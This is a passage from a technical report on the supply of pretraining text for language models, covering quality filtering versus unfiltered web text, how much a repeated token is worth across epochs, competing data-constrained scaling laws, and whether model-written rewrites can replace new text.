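Mohri and colleagues, at Stanford University, asked which dataset gives the lowest loss if a developer can use as much compute as needed. Training on all of Common Crawl was far beyond their budget, so they drew random samples of the pool, from 670 million to 10 billion tokens, and applied the filters to each sample. They then trained dense models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters, varying the length of training. They also tuned the weight decay, which limits how large the parameters grow, to reduce the harm from repeated text. They measured the average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of model-written textbook-style documents, all of which are fairly clean text.

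On the 670-million-token sample, the 15-million-parameter model did worse on unfiltered text than on four of the five filtered versions, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. For models with at least 330 million parameters, unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than every filtered version, and larger models reached that point sooner. Unfiltered text was the worst choice at low compute and the best at high compute. Benchmark scores were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

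The strictest filter kept only about 14 million tokens of the sample, which put it at a disadvantage. The team therefore replaced those with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than the simple rules had left, but this text still performed worse than the unfiltered text at high compute.

The team then deliberately added either strings of random letters or extra web documents with their words shuffled. The shuffled documents amounted to as much as eight times the size of the original sample. The junk made small models worse, but the gap shrank as the models grew. The 330-million-parameter model ended up better with shuffled documents than without them, except at the largest amount, where the team expected it to catch up with longer training. A shuffled document still shows which words occur together, so a model can learn from it that "Paris" and "France" are related. The benefit vanished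 for the first token of a document, where the model cannot tell whether the words that follow will be in order.

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can store what it learns from poor text separately from what it learns from good text. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model learning several unrelated tasks. If the model has enough capacity for all the tasks, the poor ones don't increase its error. Otherwise, the tasks compete for capacity and its error rises.

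Factually wrong text is a different problem, because it can teach a model the wrong answer. In a second simplified model, a large network answers by a weighted vote among similar examples in its training text. The reduction in loss from a filter is then

gain = −ln(p + (1 − p) × r)

Here p is the share of the relevant text that gives the right answer, and r is the filter's pass rate for wrong text divided by its pass rate for right text. A filter helps only if r is below 1. To estimate p, the team searched Common Crawl for text related to MMLU questions and had a language model judge it. For college biology, the search found an average of 2.67 documents per question that supported the right answer and 0.17 that contradicted it. This makes p about 0.94, so even a perfect filter would lower the loss by only about 0.06. The search covered a few subjects with unusual keywords, and misleading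 text may be more common on contested topics.

The main result comes from very small samples. The best model in the 670-million-token experiment reached a loss of 3.37, which is poor by the standards of released models, because its sample was about 1/22,000 the size of Llama 3's corpus. A filter that keeps 13% of such a sample leaves only 87 million tokens for a billion-parameter model, while the same filter applied to the full pool leaves 31 trillion.

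The team recognized the problem and repeated the comparison with the simple rules on larger samples. With a 1B model, the unfiltered text overtook the filtered text after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through 2 billion tokens and ten passes through 10 billion, so the compute needed grows faster than the corpus. With an 80M model, the unfiltered text never overtook the filtered text on the largest sample. Larger models needed far fewer passes, and from this pattern the team estimated that training on the full pool of 240 trillion tokens would beat training on the filtered text at about 10³⁰ FLOP.

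A run of 10³⁰ FLOP would use about 2,000 times the compute of the largest pretraining runs the paper cites. The paper notes a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, and if compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, runs would reach 10³⁰ about a year and a half later. Both methods behind the estimate imply very large models. One assumes 600 tokens per parameter, which at 10³⁰ FLOP means about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes through the pool. The other assumes four passes, which means about 170 trillion parameters. The largest model in the earlier comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. Both methods also extrapolate from 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion, a factor of 24,000.

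Small samples also leave out most of the duplicates in the full pool. The experiments used no mixture-of-experts models, no specialized ordering of text and no post-training. They are good evidence that the best filter gets looser as models and budgets grow, and that large models tolerate a surprising amount of low-quality text. The claim that training on unfiltered text will eventually work best relies on extrapolating far beyond the experiments, and the team expects filtering to matter wherever compute is limited.

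### How much progress has come from better text

In an experiment from September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han tried to separate the gains from better text from the gains from better model designs. They took a typical open model recipe and a typical open text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from Common Crawl. They trained models on combinations of recipe and collection at budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, choosing the best model size for each, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

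At 10¹⁹ FLOP, models trained on the 2025 text needed 12.0 times less compute to reach the same score as models trained on the 2019 text. The 2025 model recipe reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. By this measure, better text contributed about three times as much as a better model recipe.

The two gains, 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold, partly overlap. If they were fully independent, the combined gain would be about 44-fold, but the measured improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. However, Patel and Han found that a model effect plus a text effect together explained 88% of the variation in scores.

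The ranking of datasets also depends on the choice of tests. Models trained on The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, scored worse than models trained on the much smaller OpenWebText. Patel and Han attribute this to the tests, which mostly ask questions in ordinary English. The order might well have been reversed on a programming test.

They doubted that the result would hold for larger models. Small models have little capacity, so developers have to choose their text carefully, while a large model may do best with almost everything that could be useful. Much of the work on model design was also meant to make very large runs possible, and an experiment at this scale can't measure that benefit. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP trains a model of about 300 million parameters on 6 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText has enough text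 for a single pass. The experiment therefore measures the value of better text when text is plentiful and a strict filter has no downside.

Most of the later collections are also selections from the same archive. Choosing better pages from a fixed archive can raise scores for a while, but those gains have a limit that gains from new pages would not have. Patel and Han note this, but did not test model-written text.

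### No single number of good tokens

The number of high-quality tokens left after filtering depends on the model, the training compute and the purpose. A developer who wants only mathematics from the web may have about 120 billion. For a general model with 1.2 billion parameters, Liu's results suggest using the best fifth of the deduplicated English text, or about 0.7 trillion tokens. If Mohri's extrapolation is right, a developer with 10³⁰ FLOP could use all 240 trillion tokens in DCLM's pool, including duplicates.

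Epoch AI's usable share of 10% to 40% is therefore best read as an assumption about models of roughly today's size. If larger models could use 80% of the indexed web, the top of the range would double from about 200 to 400 trillion tokens. At the growth rate in Epoch's forecast, text would then run out only about nine months later. Hidden copies lower the estimate, perhaps by a similar factor.

Choosing how strictly to filter is hardest for a small model trained on a very large number of tokens. Strict filtering suits its limited capacity but leaves far less text than the training run needs. An 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about four passes through DCLM-Baseline. FineWeb could supply enough text for a single pass, but if it has as many copies as Liu's team found in its own corpus, roughly three-quarters of that text would be repeated.

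## What a repeated token is worth

Zuckerberg treated repeated tokens as equivalent to new ones. Four passes through a corpus help a model as much as four times the text only if it learns as much from a repeated token as from a new one.

### Two comparisons

Suppose a developer trains a model on U unique tokens for R epochs, or D = R × U tokens in total. If no more text is available, the developer can compare this run with stopping after one epoch to see whether further passes are worth the compute. To decide whether to collect more text, the developer can compare it with a model of the same size trained once on D unique tokens. Both runs use the same compute, so the gap in performance shows how much is lost by repeating text.

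A second epoch can lower the loss a lot compared with stopping and still fall slightly short of new text. To put both on one scale, Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, look for the number of new tokens, U_eq, that would give the same loss in a single epoch. The value of a repeated token is then

value = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

If two passes over 10 trillion tokens match one pass over 19 trillion, each repeated token is worth 0.9 of a new one. A value of zero means the extra epochs didn't improve the model, and a negative value means they made it worse.

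### The four-epoch rule

For several years the standard reference was *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on as many as 900 billion tokens. An 8.7B model trained for four epochs (full passes) on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion. From this result, developers drew the rule that training for up to about four epochs is nearly as good as training on new text.

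The team also replaced the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla law with an effective number:

D_eff = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/15))]

By this formula, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of new text and 16 epochs are worth about 10.5. The effective amount never exceeds 16 times the unique text, however long training continues.

The formula cannot describe a model that gets worse with repetition, because D_eff always rises with R. Some of the team's models did get worse, and the formula greatly underestimated their loss. The team expected suitable regularization (changes to training that discourage memorizing) to keep models from getting worse.

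### Measuring the value directly

Chai and Xiong trained 175 models of 23 to 361 million parameters on web pages from Common Crawl. The runs had 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter and lasted 1 to 16 epochs. For each model size, they also measured how loss falls with new text, so they could estimate the value of repeated tokens from real runs instead of a fitted law.

A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one at every budget. With more epochs, the average value of repeated tokens fell, and it fell fastest when there were few training tokens per parameter. At 300 training tokens per parameter, the average was still about 0.65 after eight epochs. At 5, it was zero or negative.

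The cost compared with new text depends on a single quantity:

z = (R − 1) × N / U

extra loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07

N here counts all the parameters, including the table that converts tokens into numbers, and z is the extra epochs divided by the unique tokens per parameter. Because the exponent is close to 1, doubling the extra epochs, doubling the model size or halving the corpus roughly doubles the extra loss. The formula explains 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the extra loss across the 113 runs where repetition made a measurable difference.

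Chai and Xiong report loss in bits per byte of text. At about four bytes per token, 0.01 bits per byte is roughly 0.028 nats per token, the unit used in the Chinchilla law. If a model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, and those tokens come from four epochs, z is 0.6 and the extra loss is about 0.03 nats per token. With 16 epochs, z is 12 and the extra loss is about 0.8, or 25 times as much.

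Repeated tokens fall to half the value of new ones after about

R_c = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

epochs, where D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter. This gives five or six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and between ten and eleven at 300. Half is the average over all the repeated tokens, so by then the latest epoch is worth less than half.

The four-epoch rule therefore understates how much repetition an overtrained model can tolerate. Chai and Xiong trained a model of about 59 million parameters twice on 25 billion tokens, or about 850 training tokens per parameter. Its loss was 1.0308 bits per byte, compared with 1.0296 for a model trained once on 50 billion new tokens. The smallest difference they could reliably measure was 0.002, which is larger than this gap. They estimated that a token in the second epoch was worth 0.85 of a new token, with a plausible range of 0.63 to 1.12.

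Four passes through the 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline give an 8B model a z of about 0.006, so the formula gives an extra loss of less than 0.001. Under the Chinchilla law, going from 3.8 to 15 trillion new tokens should lower the loss by 0.02 to 0.04, so four passes would give nearly all of that reduction. But an 8B model is 22 times larger than the largest model in the grid, and an extra loss this small was too small to detect in the experiments. For a 70B model, a second pass through 15 trillion tokens gives a similar z, so Zuckerberg's remark was probably close to right.

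### Whether larger models tolerate less repetition

Earlier studies disagreed about whether repetition hurts larger models more. Xue and colleagues (2023) found that it does, while Muennighoff and colleagues found that four epochs did almost no harm to models with several billion parameters. Chai and Xiong attribute the disagreement to what each experiment held constant as the models grew, and they ran all three versions of the experiment.

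| Held constant as the model grows | What happens to z | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens (1 billion) | Rises with model size | The best number of epochs fell from 15.3 at 127M parameters to 3.6 at 2B |
| Unique tokens per parameter (2.5) | Changes little | The best number stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 on web pages and drifted from 3.1 to 2.5 on code |
| Training tokens per parameter (20), half of them from a subset repeated eight times | Changes little | From 45M to 1.2B parameters, the extra loss fell by a third on web pages and a fifth on code |

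With a fixed corpus, a larger model has fewer unique tokens per parameter, so each extra epoch hurts it more. After 32 epochs on the same billion tokens, the 2B model's loss was 0.5 bits per byte worse than after one epoch, while the 14M model's loss had not clearly started to rise even after 64. Xue's team also held the corpus fixed. Muennighoff's four-epoch runs were near 20 training tokens per parameter, where repetition raises the loss by only about 0.01 bits per byte. A larger model needs fewer epochs only if its corpus has not grown with it.

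One disagreement remains. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion unique tokens. They used a formula like Muennighoff's, but let its ceiling vary:

ceiling = K × (U/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41

The ceiling is the most that repetition can add, as a multiple of the corpus, and K is a fitted constant. The ceiling falls as models grow and as tokens per parameter increase. Qin's team concluded that the four-epoch rule holds only for models of about 3 billion parameters trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and that larger or more overtrained models should repeat data less. Chai and Xiong found the opposite trend with tokens per parameter.

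For the 59M model trained twice on 25 billion tokens, Qin's constants give a value of 0.84, almost exactly what Chai and Xiong measured. The two results differ at larger sizes. For the 8B model and DCLM-Baseline, Qin's ceiling is about 0.4, so four epochs would be worth no more than 1.4 epochs of new text and would bring only about a quarter of the gain from new text.

Chai and Xiong's evidence is more direct than a value inferred from a fitted law, which can change a lot with a tiny error in loss. They could compare 80 repeated runs with a one-epoch run on the same amount of unique text, and 21 of the 80 ended with a higher loss. An effective-data formula like Qin's can't produce that result. With text per parameter held constant, Qin's ceiling would fall to a fifth between 23 million and 1.2 billion parameters, yet the best number of epochs on web pages hardly changed. However, Qin's team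 tuned weight decay and Chai and Xiong used none, so the two groups trained somewhat different kinds of model. Nobody has published a test at 8 billion parameters and hundreds of tokens per parameter that would settle the question.

### A larger model or more epochs

A developer with a fixed corpus and extra compute can enlarge the model or repeat the text more. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended putting slightly more of the compute into repetition. In one test with 25 billion unique tokens, their model outperformed one sized by the Chinchilla law, despite having 27% fewer parameters.

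Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) give the opposite advice in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs, and added a penalty to the Chinchilla law that grows with (R − 1) × N/U, the same quantity as z. In the most detailed version of their law, each additional epoch does more damage than the one before. Beyond a certain compute budget, they recommend training a larger model for fewer epochs.

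They then trained the models that each law predicted would perform best. The table shows the results for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Lower perplexity is better.

| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700M | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950M | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2B | 3 | 17.73 |

Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the older study's Chinchilla constants, which Muennighoff's team had taken from Hoffmann's runs rather than fitting to its own. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in the team's one-epoch results, while constants fitted to its own runs explained 99%. With the refitted constants, the two analyses agreed.

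Based on their fit, Chai and Xiong recommend increasing model size and epochs together, each roughly with the square root of compute, until the loss stops falling. They say this differs from Lovelace's recommendation to cut epochs because Lovelace's applies to models with fewer than five training tokens per parameter, which their own grid did not cover.

### Training methods that reduce the harm

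When repetition starts to hurt also depends on the training method. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go with 200 million unique tokens and no limit on compute. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many epochs or too many parameters made the loss rise, and a 1.4B-parameter model did worse than a 600M one. When they tuned weight decay for each model size, the best value for the largest models was about 30 times higher, and loss fell steadily as models grew.

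The loss fell toward a limit, though, which the fitted curve puts at 3.43 as the number of parameters grows without bound. Ensembling, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models, lowered the limit to 3.27 with 300M models. The ordinary method would have needed 5.17 times as much text to match the limit from combining ensembling with larger models. Running many models for each answer takes a lot of computation, but the team trained a single 300M model to imitate an ensemble of eight and kept 83% of the improvement.

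Lovelace's team found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty for repetition by about 70%. It also made one-epoch training worse, so the higher setting helps only when a run repeats its text heavily. With 250 million unique tokens, the two settings were about equal at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, perplexity was 20.34 with the higher setting and 23.13 with the lower one.

Other methods change what the model sees on each pass. Xu and colleagues trained on a second copy of each passage with random tokens hidden, while keeping strong weight decay. This lowered the loss of a 1.4B model from 3.347 to 3.317, which they estimate is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. They also tested diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens and had seemed much more resistant to repetition than ordinary models. At 257 million parameters with weak weight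 decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42, so most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage came from training the ordinary model with too little weight decay.

The same caution applies to *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its 150M model, trained on 75 million tokens, reached its lowest loss of 4.015 at epoch 16 and then got steadily worse. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered the minimum to 3.841. The best combination, which also trained the model to read some passages backward and to predict tokens further ahead, reached 3.805. Rearranging passages so the model had to fill in a missing middle section barely delayed overfitting. Chen and Zhang's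 team used a weight decay of 0.033, while Kim's team found 0.8 best for a model of the same size, so stronger weight decay might have provided part of the gain.

Chai and Xiong found that splitting repeated text into different tokens on each pass raised the loss at four epochs or fewer but lowered it by 0.154 bits per byte at 16. Training on each block of text several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, had a larger effect, raising the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte with the same tokens and number of repeats. The type of text matters too. By 16 epochs, the loss of a small model trained only on code had risen 0.16 above its minimum, while the loss of one trained on books had not risen.

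### Repeating only the best text

When developers repeat text, they usually repeat only a small, valuable part of the corpus, such as mathematics, and fill the rest of the run with ordinary web pages. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied this at Apple in more than 2,000 runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. In one set of runs, they mixed a limited amount of German text with unlimited English. The loss on German kept improving for as many as 15 to 20 passes through the German text, far beyond the four-epoch rule. The team's explanation is that the constant supply of new English text keeps the model from memorizing the German.

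In Chai and Xiong's experiments, replacing part of a run with repeats never gave a measurable improvement over new text from the same source. The repeats did only about a quarter of the harm that the formula for a fully repeated corpus predicts, and they did less when they were spread over more text. Repeating half of the training text twice was less harmful than repeating a smaller portion four times, even though the total number of repeats was the same.

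Sedova and colleagues also compared repetition with a looser quality filter. They mixed the top-scoring 1% of a web sample, about 26 million tokens, with unfiltered pages, then widened the selection to the top 5%, 10% and 20%. The top 5% gave the lowest loss until about 5 billion training tokens, after which the top 10% did better. By 30 billion tokens, the top 10% had a loss of 2.33, against 2.80 for the top 1%. The wider selection did better even though the test used the quality classifier's own training text, which should favor the strictest filter. A developer running short of excellent text should therefore add good text before repeating the excellent text many times.

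Small experiments can understate the harm of repeating a scarce source, because the source repeats much less in a short run than in the full one. Developers commonly test mixes of sources in short runs and use the results to choose the mix for the full run. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) attributes this practice to Llama 3's developers as well. For a 1.17B model trained on a mix of selected Wikipedia articles and web pages, a test with 1/16 of the tokens missed the best share of web text by 85 percentage points. Shrinking the scarce source by the same factor as the run, so that it repeated as often as in the full run, cut the error to 10 points.

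### Repeating 50 trillion tokens

In Chai and Xiong's fit, using more compute on a fixed corpus helps only up to a point. With 500 million unique tokens, the predicted loss is lowest for a model of 164 million parameters, or about three unique tokens per parameter, trained for 5.3 epochs, which takes 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Beyond that, within the range of their experiments, using more compute for either a larger model or more epochs raises the loss. With a billion unique tokens, the best model has 297 million parameters and trains for 5.6 epochs.

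The usable text on the indexed web is roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens. Suppose the proportions from the 500-million-token corpus also hold for 50 trillion. The model would have about 16 trillion parameters and train on about 265 trillion tokens, so the run would take

6 × (1.64 × 10¹³) × (2.65 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP

This is about 700 times the compute of Llama 3 405B. If the largest runs reach 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, in line with one forecast, they would pass this level in about 2029. But the calculation extrapolates from small dense models trained without weight decay, over five orders of magnitude in both text and model size. Nobody knows how it applies to mixtures of experts, where each expert trains on only part of the text.

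The proportions probably would not hold at that scale. In Chai and Xiong's formula, the loss added by repetition depends only on the number of epochs and the unique tokens per parameter, not on the size of the corpus. The gain from additional text, however, shrinks as the corpus grows. For the 16-trillion-parameter model, the formula gives an added loss of about 0.08 for five epochs. Under the Chinchilla law, even unlimited new text beyond the first 50 trillion tokens would lower the loss by only 0.06 with the published constants, or 0.02 with the revised ones, so five epochs would raise the loss overall.

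Adjusting the published Chinchilla law for the lower value of repeated tokens gives a more modest optimum. Among models with at least five training tokens per parameter, the lowest loss comes from a model with about 2.4 trillion parameters trained for four to five epochs, which takes about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With the revised constants, the lowest loss comes from the largest model in that range, trained for little more than one epoch. These estimates combine two laws fitted to different text, so they show the direction of the error better than its size.

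Even the more favorable proportions only postpone the limit. At 5.3 epochs, repeated tokens are worth about half as much as new ones on average, so the 4.3 extra epochs add the equivalent of about 2.2 epochs of new text. Fifty trillion tokens would then be worth about 160 trillion. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, that delays the shortage by about 16 months. The 5.17-fold gain that Kim's team estimated would delay it by less than two years, and only if the gain held at this scale and compute were free. Epoch AI's forecast already allows for a multiplier of up to 5, so neither delay pushes its date back further. Removing the limit would take a training method that keeps lowering the loss on a fixed corpus indefinitely, but the loss in the Kim team's experiments levels off.

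The shortage hardly matters for an 8B model. Fifty trillion tokens would give it more than 6,000 unique tokens per parameter, so by Chai and Xiong's formula several more passes over them would help almost as much as the same amount of new text. But even new text would improve the model only slightly after 15 trillion tokens, and repeated text cannot do better.

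## Whether text written or rewritten by models can take the place of new text

A developer who is short of new text can also train on synthetic text, which is text written by a model. There are several kinds, with different limits. For example, if one model rewords a page before each pass, the model in training trains on different sentences each time, so it may learn more than it would from repeating the same page.

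### Kinds of synthetic text

To make a rewritten document, a developer gives a model a real web page and an instruction such as "Rewrite the document as a comprehensive FAQ". The facts are supposed to come from the page.

A generated document starts from only a topic or a short seed, so its content comes from what the generator already knows. Hugging Face used the Mixtral 8x7B model to write Cosmopedia, a textbook-style collection of 25 billion tokens. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens from different collections. Across 12 benchmarks, the models averaged 10.3 out of 100 when trained on Cosmopedia and 13.8 when trained on DCLM-Baseline, a collection of web text.

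When a problem's answer can be checked, a program test or a calculator rejects the model's wrong answers. The check adds information that the model did not have, so a model trained on the answers that pass can in principle become better than the one that wrote them. But such checks exist only for subjects such as mathematics and code, and developers use them mostly in reinforcement learning.

Returns can also diminish in mathematics. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by a different Qin team from the one that studied repetition. Qin, Dong and colleagues continued training models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematical text that a much larger model had written from web pages. The gains leveled off near 300 billion tokens, and larger models needed fewer tokens to reach that plateau.

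### How rewriting works and what it costs

The developer chooses source pages and writes an instruction for rewriting them. A generator, usually a small model tuned to follow instructions, then produces a new version of each page. Its word choice is partly random, so it can produce many versions of one page. Some developers use a classifier to discard weak rewrites. The developer then trains on a mix of rewrites and original pages.

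Roberts and colleagues estimate the total compute as

C = 6 × N × D + 4 × N_r × R × D

A model that rewrites pretraining text uses about 2 FLOP per parameter to read each source token and another 2 to write each new one. When training an 8B model, using a 1.7B generator adds about 14% to the compute spent on each rewritten token. A 70B generator would need almost six times as much compute to rewrite a token as the 8B model needs to train on it.

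A small generator is usually good enough. Niklaus and colleagues tested Gemma 3 generators of several sizes with a prompt that turns pages into mathematical word problems. The average score was 13.8 with a 270-million-parameter generator, 15.3 with a 1B generator and 14.8 with a 27B one. When the model being trained had 6.2B parameters, a 12B generator beat the 1B generator by only 0.2 points. The team then used a 1.7B model to write the 486-billion-token FinePhrase dataset in about 14,700 GPU hours. The 2025 project *Recycling the Web* used a 70B model and about 352,000 GPU hours to write 400 billion tokens. At FinePhrase's speed, 15 trillion tokens would take about 450,000 GPU hours, or 7% of what Meta used to train Llama 3 70B.

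### Rewrites against repeated, weaker and new text

A gain from rewriting can mean that rewrites are better than repeated text, lower-quality text or new text of similar quality. Only a gain over new text would show that rewrites can fully replace it.

*Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto et al., 2024) made Wikipedia-style rewriting well known. Later tests gave mixed results. In *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2026), the method raised the average score of a 400-million-parameter model by about 3% but lowered that of a 2.8-billion-parameter model by about 4%, compared with training on original text alone.

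Yu and Xiong started with 72 billion tokens of web text and used a quality classifier to select the best 7.2 billion. They used reinforcement learning to train a small generator to rewrite text, rewarding it for writing well and for preserving the source's meaning, structure and length. The generator rewrote all 72 billion tokens, and the classifier selected the best 7.2 billion tokens of the rewrites. They then trained a 1.4B model on 28.8 billion tokens, making either two passes over the original and rewritten selections combined or four passes over the original selection alone.

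On 22 tests, where 0 means guessing and 100 a perfect score, the 1.4B model got 28.6 with the original text repeated four times and up to 29.9 with RePro's rewrites. The method from *Recycling the Web*, by Nguyen, Li and colleagues, scored 29.0. Adding the next-best 7.2 billion tokens of original text instead of rewrites lowered the score to 27.1. RePro's rewrites also beat original text selected from a pool four times as large, which at the same cutoff would supply enough good tokens for a single pass. Four passes do little harm at about 20 tokens per parameter, so most of the gain probably came from better text rather than less repetition.

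In Niklaus's experiment, whether some rewrites beat new text depended on which new text they were compared with. The team mixed rewrites half and half with FineWeb pages that a classifier had rated highly for educational value. The same kind of FineWeb pages without rewrites scored 11.8, and DCLM-Baseline scored 13.8. The Wikipedia-style prompt from Nemotron-CC, NVIDIA's 2025 collection, scored 13.1, so a developer could report its rewrites as a success or a failure. Nemotron-CC's question-and-answer prompt scored 14.6. Two prompts from *BeyondWeb* (2025), by the company DatologyAI, scored 13.7 for continuing a page and 13.0 for summarizing it. The team's own prompts did better than DCLM-Baseline, with 15.3 for mathematical problems, 14.8 for tables, 14.5 for FAQs and 14.3 for tutorials.

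Other experiments start from a fixed, very small corpus. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) describes SynPro, which rephrases pages and turns them into questions, comparisons and reasoning steps. Whenever the model in training stops improving, SynPro retrains the generator to write text that model can still learn from. In one experiment, a 1.1B model had 2.2 billion original tokens. After about 18 passes over them, its average accuracy on nine tests was 51.7%. With SynPro it was 55.8%, slightly above the 55.6% reached by a model trained on 56.8 billion new tokens.

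Yu and Xiong make the strongest published claim that rewrites can match new text, but SynPro's average score hides large differences between tests. SynPro scored 45.9% on CommonsenseQA, a question-answering test, against 40.6% for new text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 49.2% against 52.6%. SynPro also had a lower loss than repetition on held-out web pages (2.771 against 2.855), but Yu and Xiong don't report this loss for the model trained on new text.

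Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured how many new tokens rewrites are worth. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens from 164,000 web pages, tuning the number of epochs and the weight decay to get the most from repetition. Its loss on new pages from the same source was 3.55. Adding 32 rewrites of each page lowered the loss to 3.41, as much as training on 1.48 times as many original tokens would have. They expected little further gain beyond 32 rewrites.

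The rewrites averaged 708 tokens, so 3.7 billion rewritten tokens helped as much as about 96 million new ones. Each rewritten token was worth about 1/39 of a new token on average, including the late rewrites, which added very little. Joining all the rewrites of a page and the original into one long document worked better, raising the multiple to 1.64. Splitting each page into pieces and inserting a model's explanation of how one piece leads to the next raised it to 1.80. Both arrangements let the model train for longer before it began to memorize.

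Roberts and colleagues compared training on rewrites with repeating the original text, using 5 billion tokens of educational web pages and models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters. Repetition alone began to raise the final loss after about three epochs. For every model size, some mixture of rewrites and original text reached a lower loss than the best run on original text alone. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% with enough compute for three epochs to 71% with enough for 24.

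They also tested rewriting where new text was plentiful. By their estimate, the best share of rewrites rose from under 10% of tokens at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP. At 10²² FLOP, a 22B model trained with that share had an average loss of 0.983 bits per byte across 16 kinds of text, compared with 1.061 for new text alone. About a third of that gain came from computer code, which is rare in the educational pages but common in the text the generator had trained on. On general English web pages from C4, the rewrites made almost no difference (0.828 against 0.827).

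| Test | Model size | Baseline | Result with rewrites | Result for baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RePro, 22 tests | 1.4B | Good original text, four passes | 29.9 | 28.6 |
| SynPro, nine tests | 1.1B | Repetition until gains stopped | 55.8% | 51.7% |
| SynPro, nine tests | 1.1B | New text | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| Niklaus and colleagues, Wikipedia-style rewrites | 1.2B | New FineWeb text | 13.1 | 11.8 |
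| Niklaus and colleagues, Wikipedia-style rewrites | 1.2B | New DCLM-Baseline text | 13.1 | 13.8 |
| Kim and colleagues, loss (lower is better) | 300M | Repetition with tuned settings | 3.41 | 3.55 |
| Roberts and colleagues, bits per byte (lower is better) | 22B | New educational pages | 0.983 | 1.061 |

The experiments on a fixed corpus are all closer to a future model with many trillions of parameters that has used up the usable web than to an overtrained small model. Their corpora had about 0.7 to 9 original tokens per parameter, while Llama 3 8B had up to 1,900.

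### The argument that rewrites hold no new facts

When a model rewrites a page about a village school, the rewrite contains only information from the page and whatever the model learned from other text. On this view, rewriting can't add information to the stock of pretraining text, because it only rearranges what people have already written. The data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, makes the argument precise. Processing a corpus can't increase the information it contains about the world, and rewriting is a form of processing if the model learned only from that corpus.

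To conclude that rewriting can't help a model, one must also assume that the generator knows nothing beyond the developer's own corpus and that the model has already learned everything it can from the original text.

The generator often has knowledge that the original corpus lacks. Roberts and colleagues used SmolLM2, which had trained on 11 trillion tokens, including good collections of mathematics and code. When the 22B model trained only on rewrites, its loss on code fell from 1.04 to 0.53 bits per byte. This helps a developer with a narrow corpus. But the added knowledge came from existing text, so a developer who has already collected that text would gain much less.

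Rewritten text can be more useful than repeated text even when the generator has almost no outside knowledge. Roberts and colleagues trained each generator on the same 5 billion tokens as the target model and made it the same size. The only outside text was 7 million tokens of example rewrites from a stronger model, which taught the generator how to rewrite. Training on the generators' rewrites still worked better than repeating the original text. In a similar test, Yu and Xiong built SynPro's generator from their own 400-million-parameter model. Average accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 46.8% for repetition and 50.3% with an outside generator. Some outside knowledge may still have entered through the instruction examples and the models that scored the rewrites. Even so, the two experiments suggest that models leave much of the information in a small corpus unused and that seeing it in other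 words helps them learn it.

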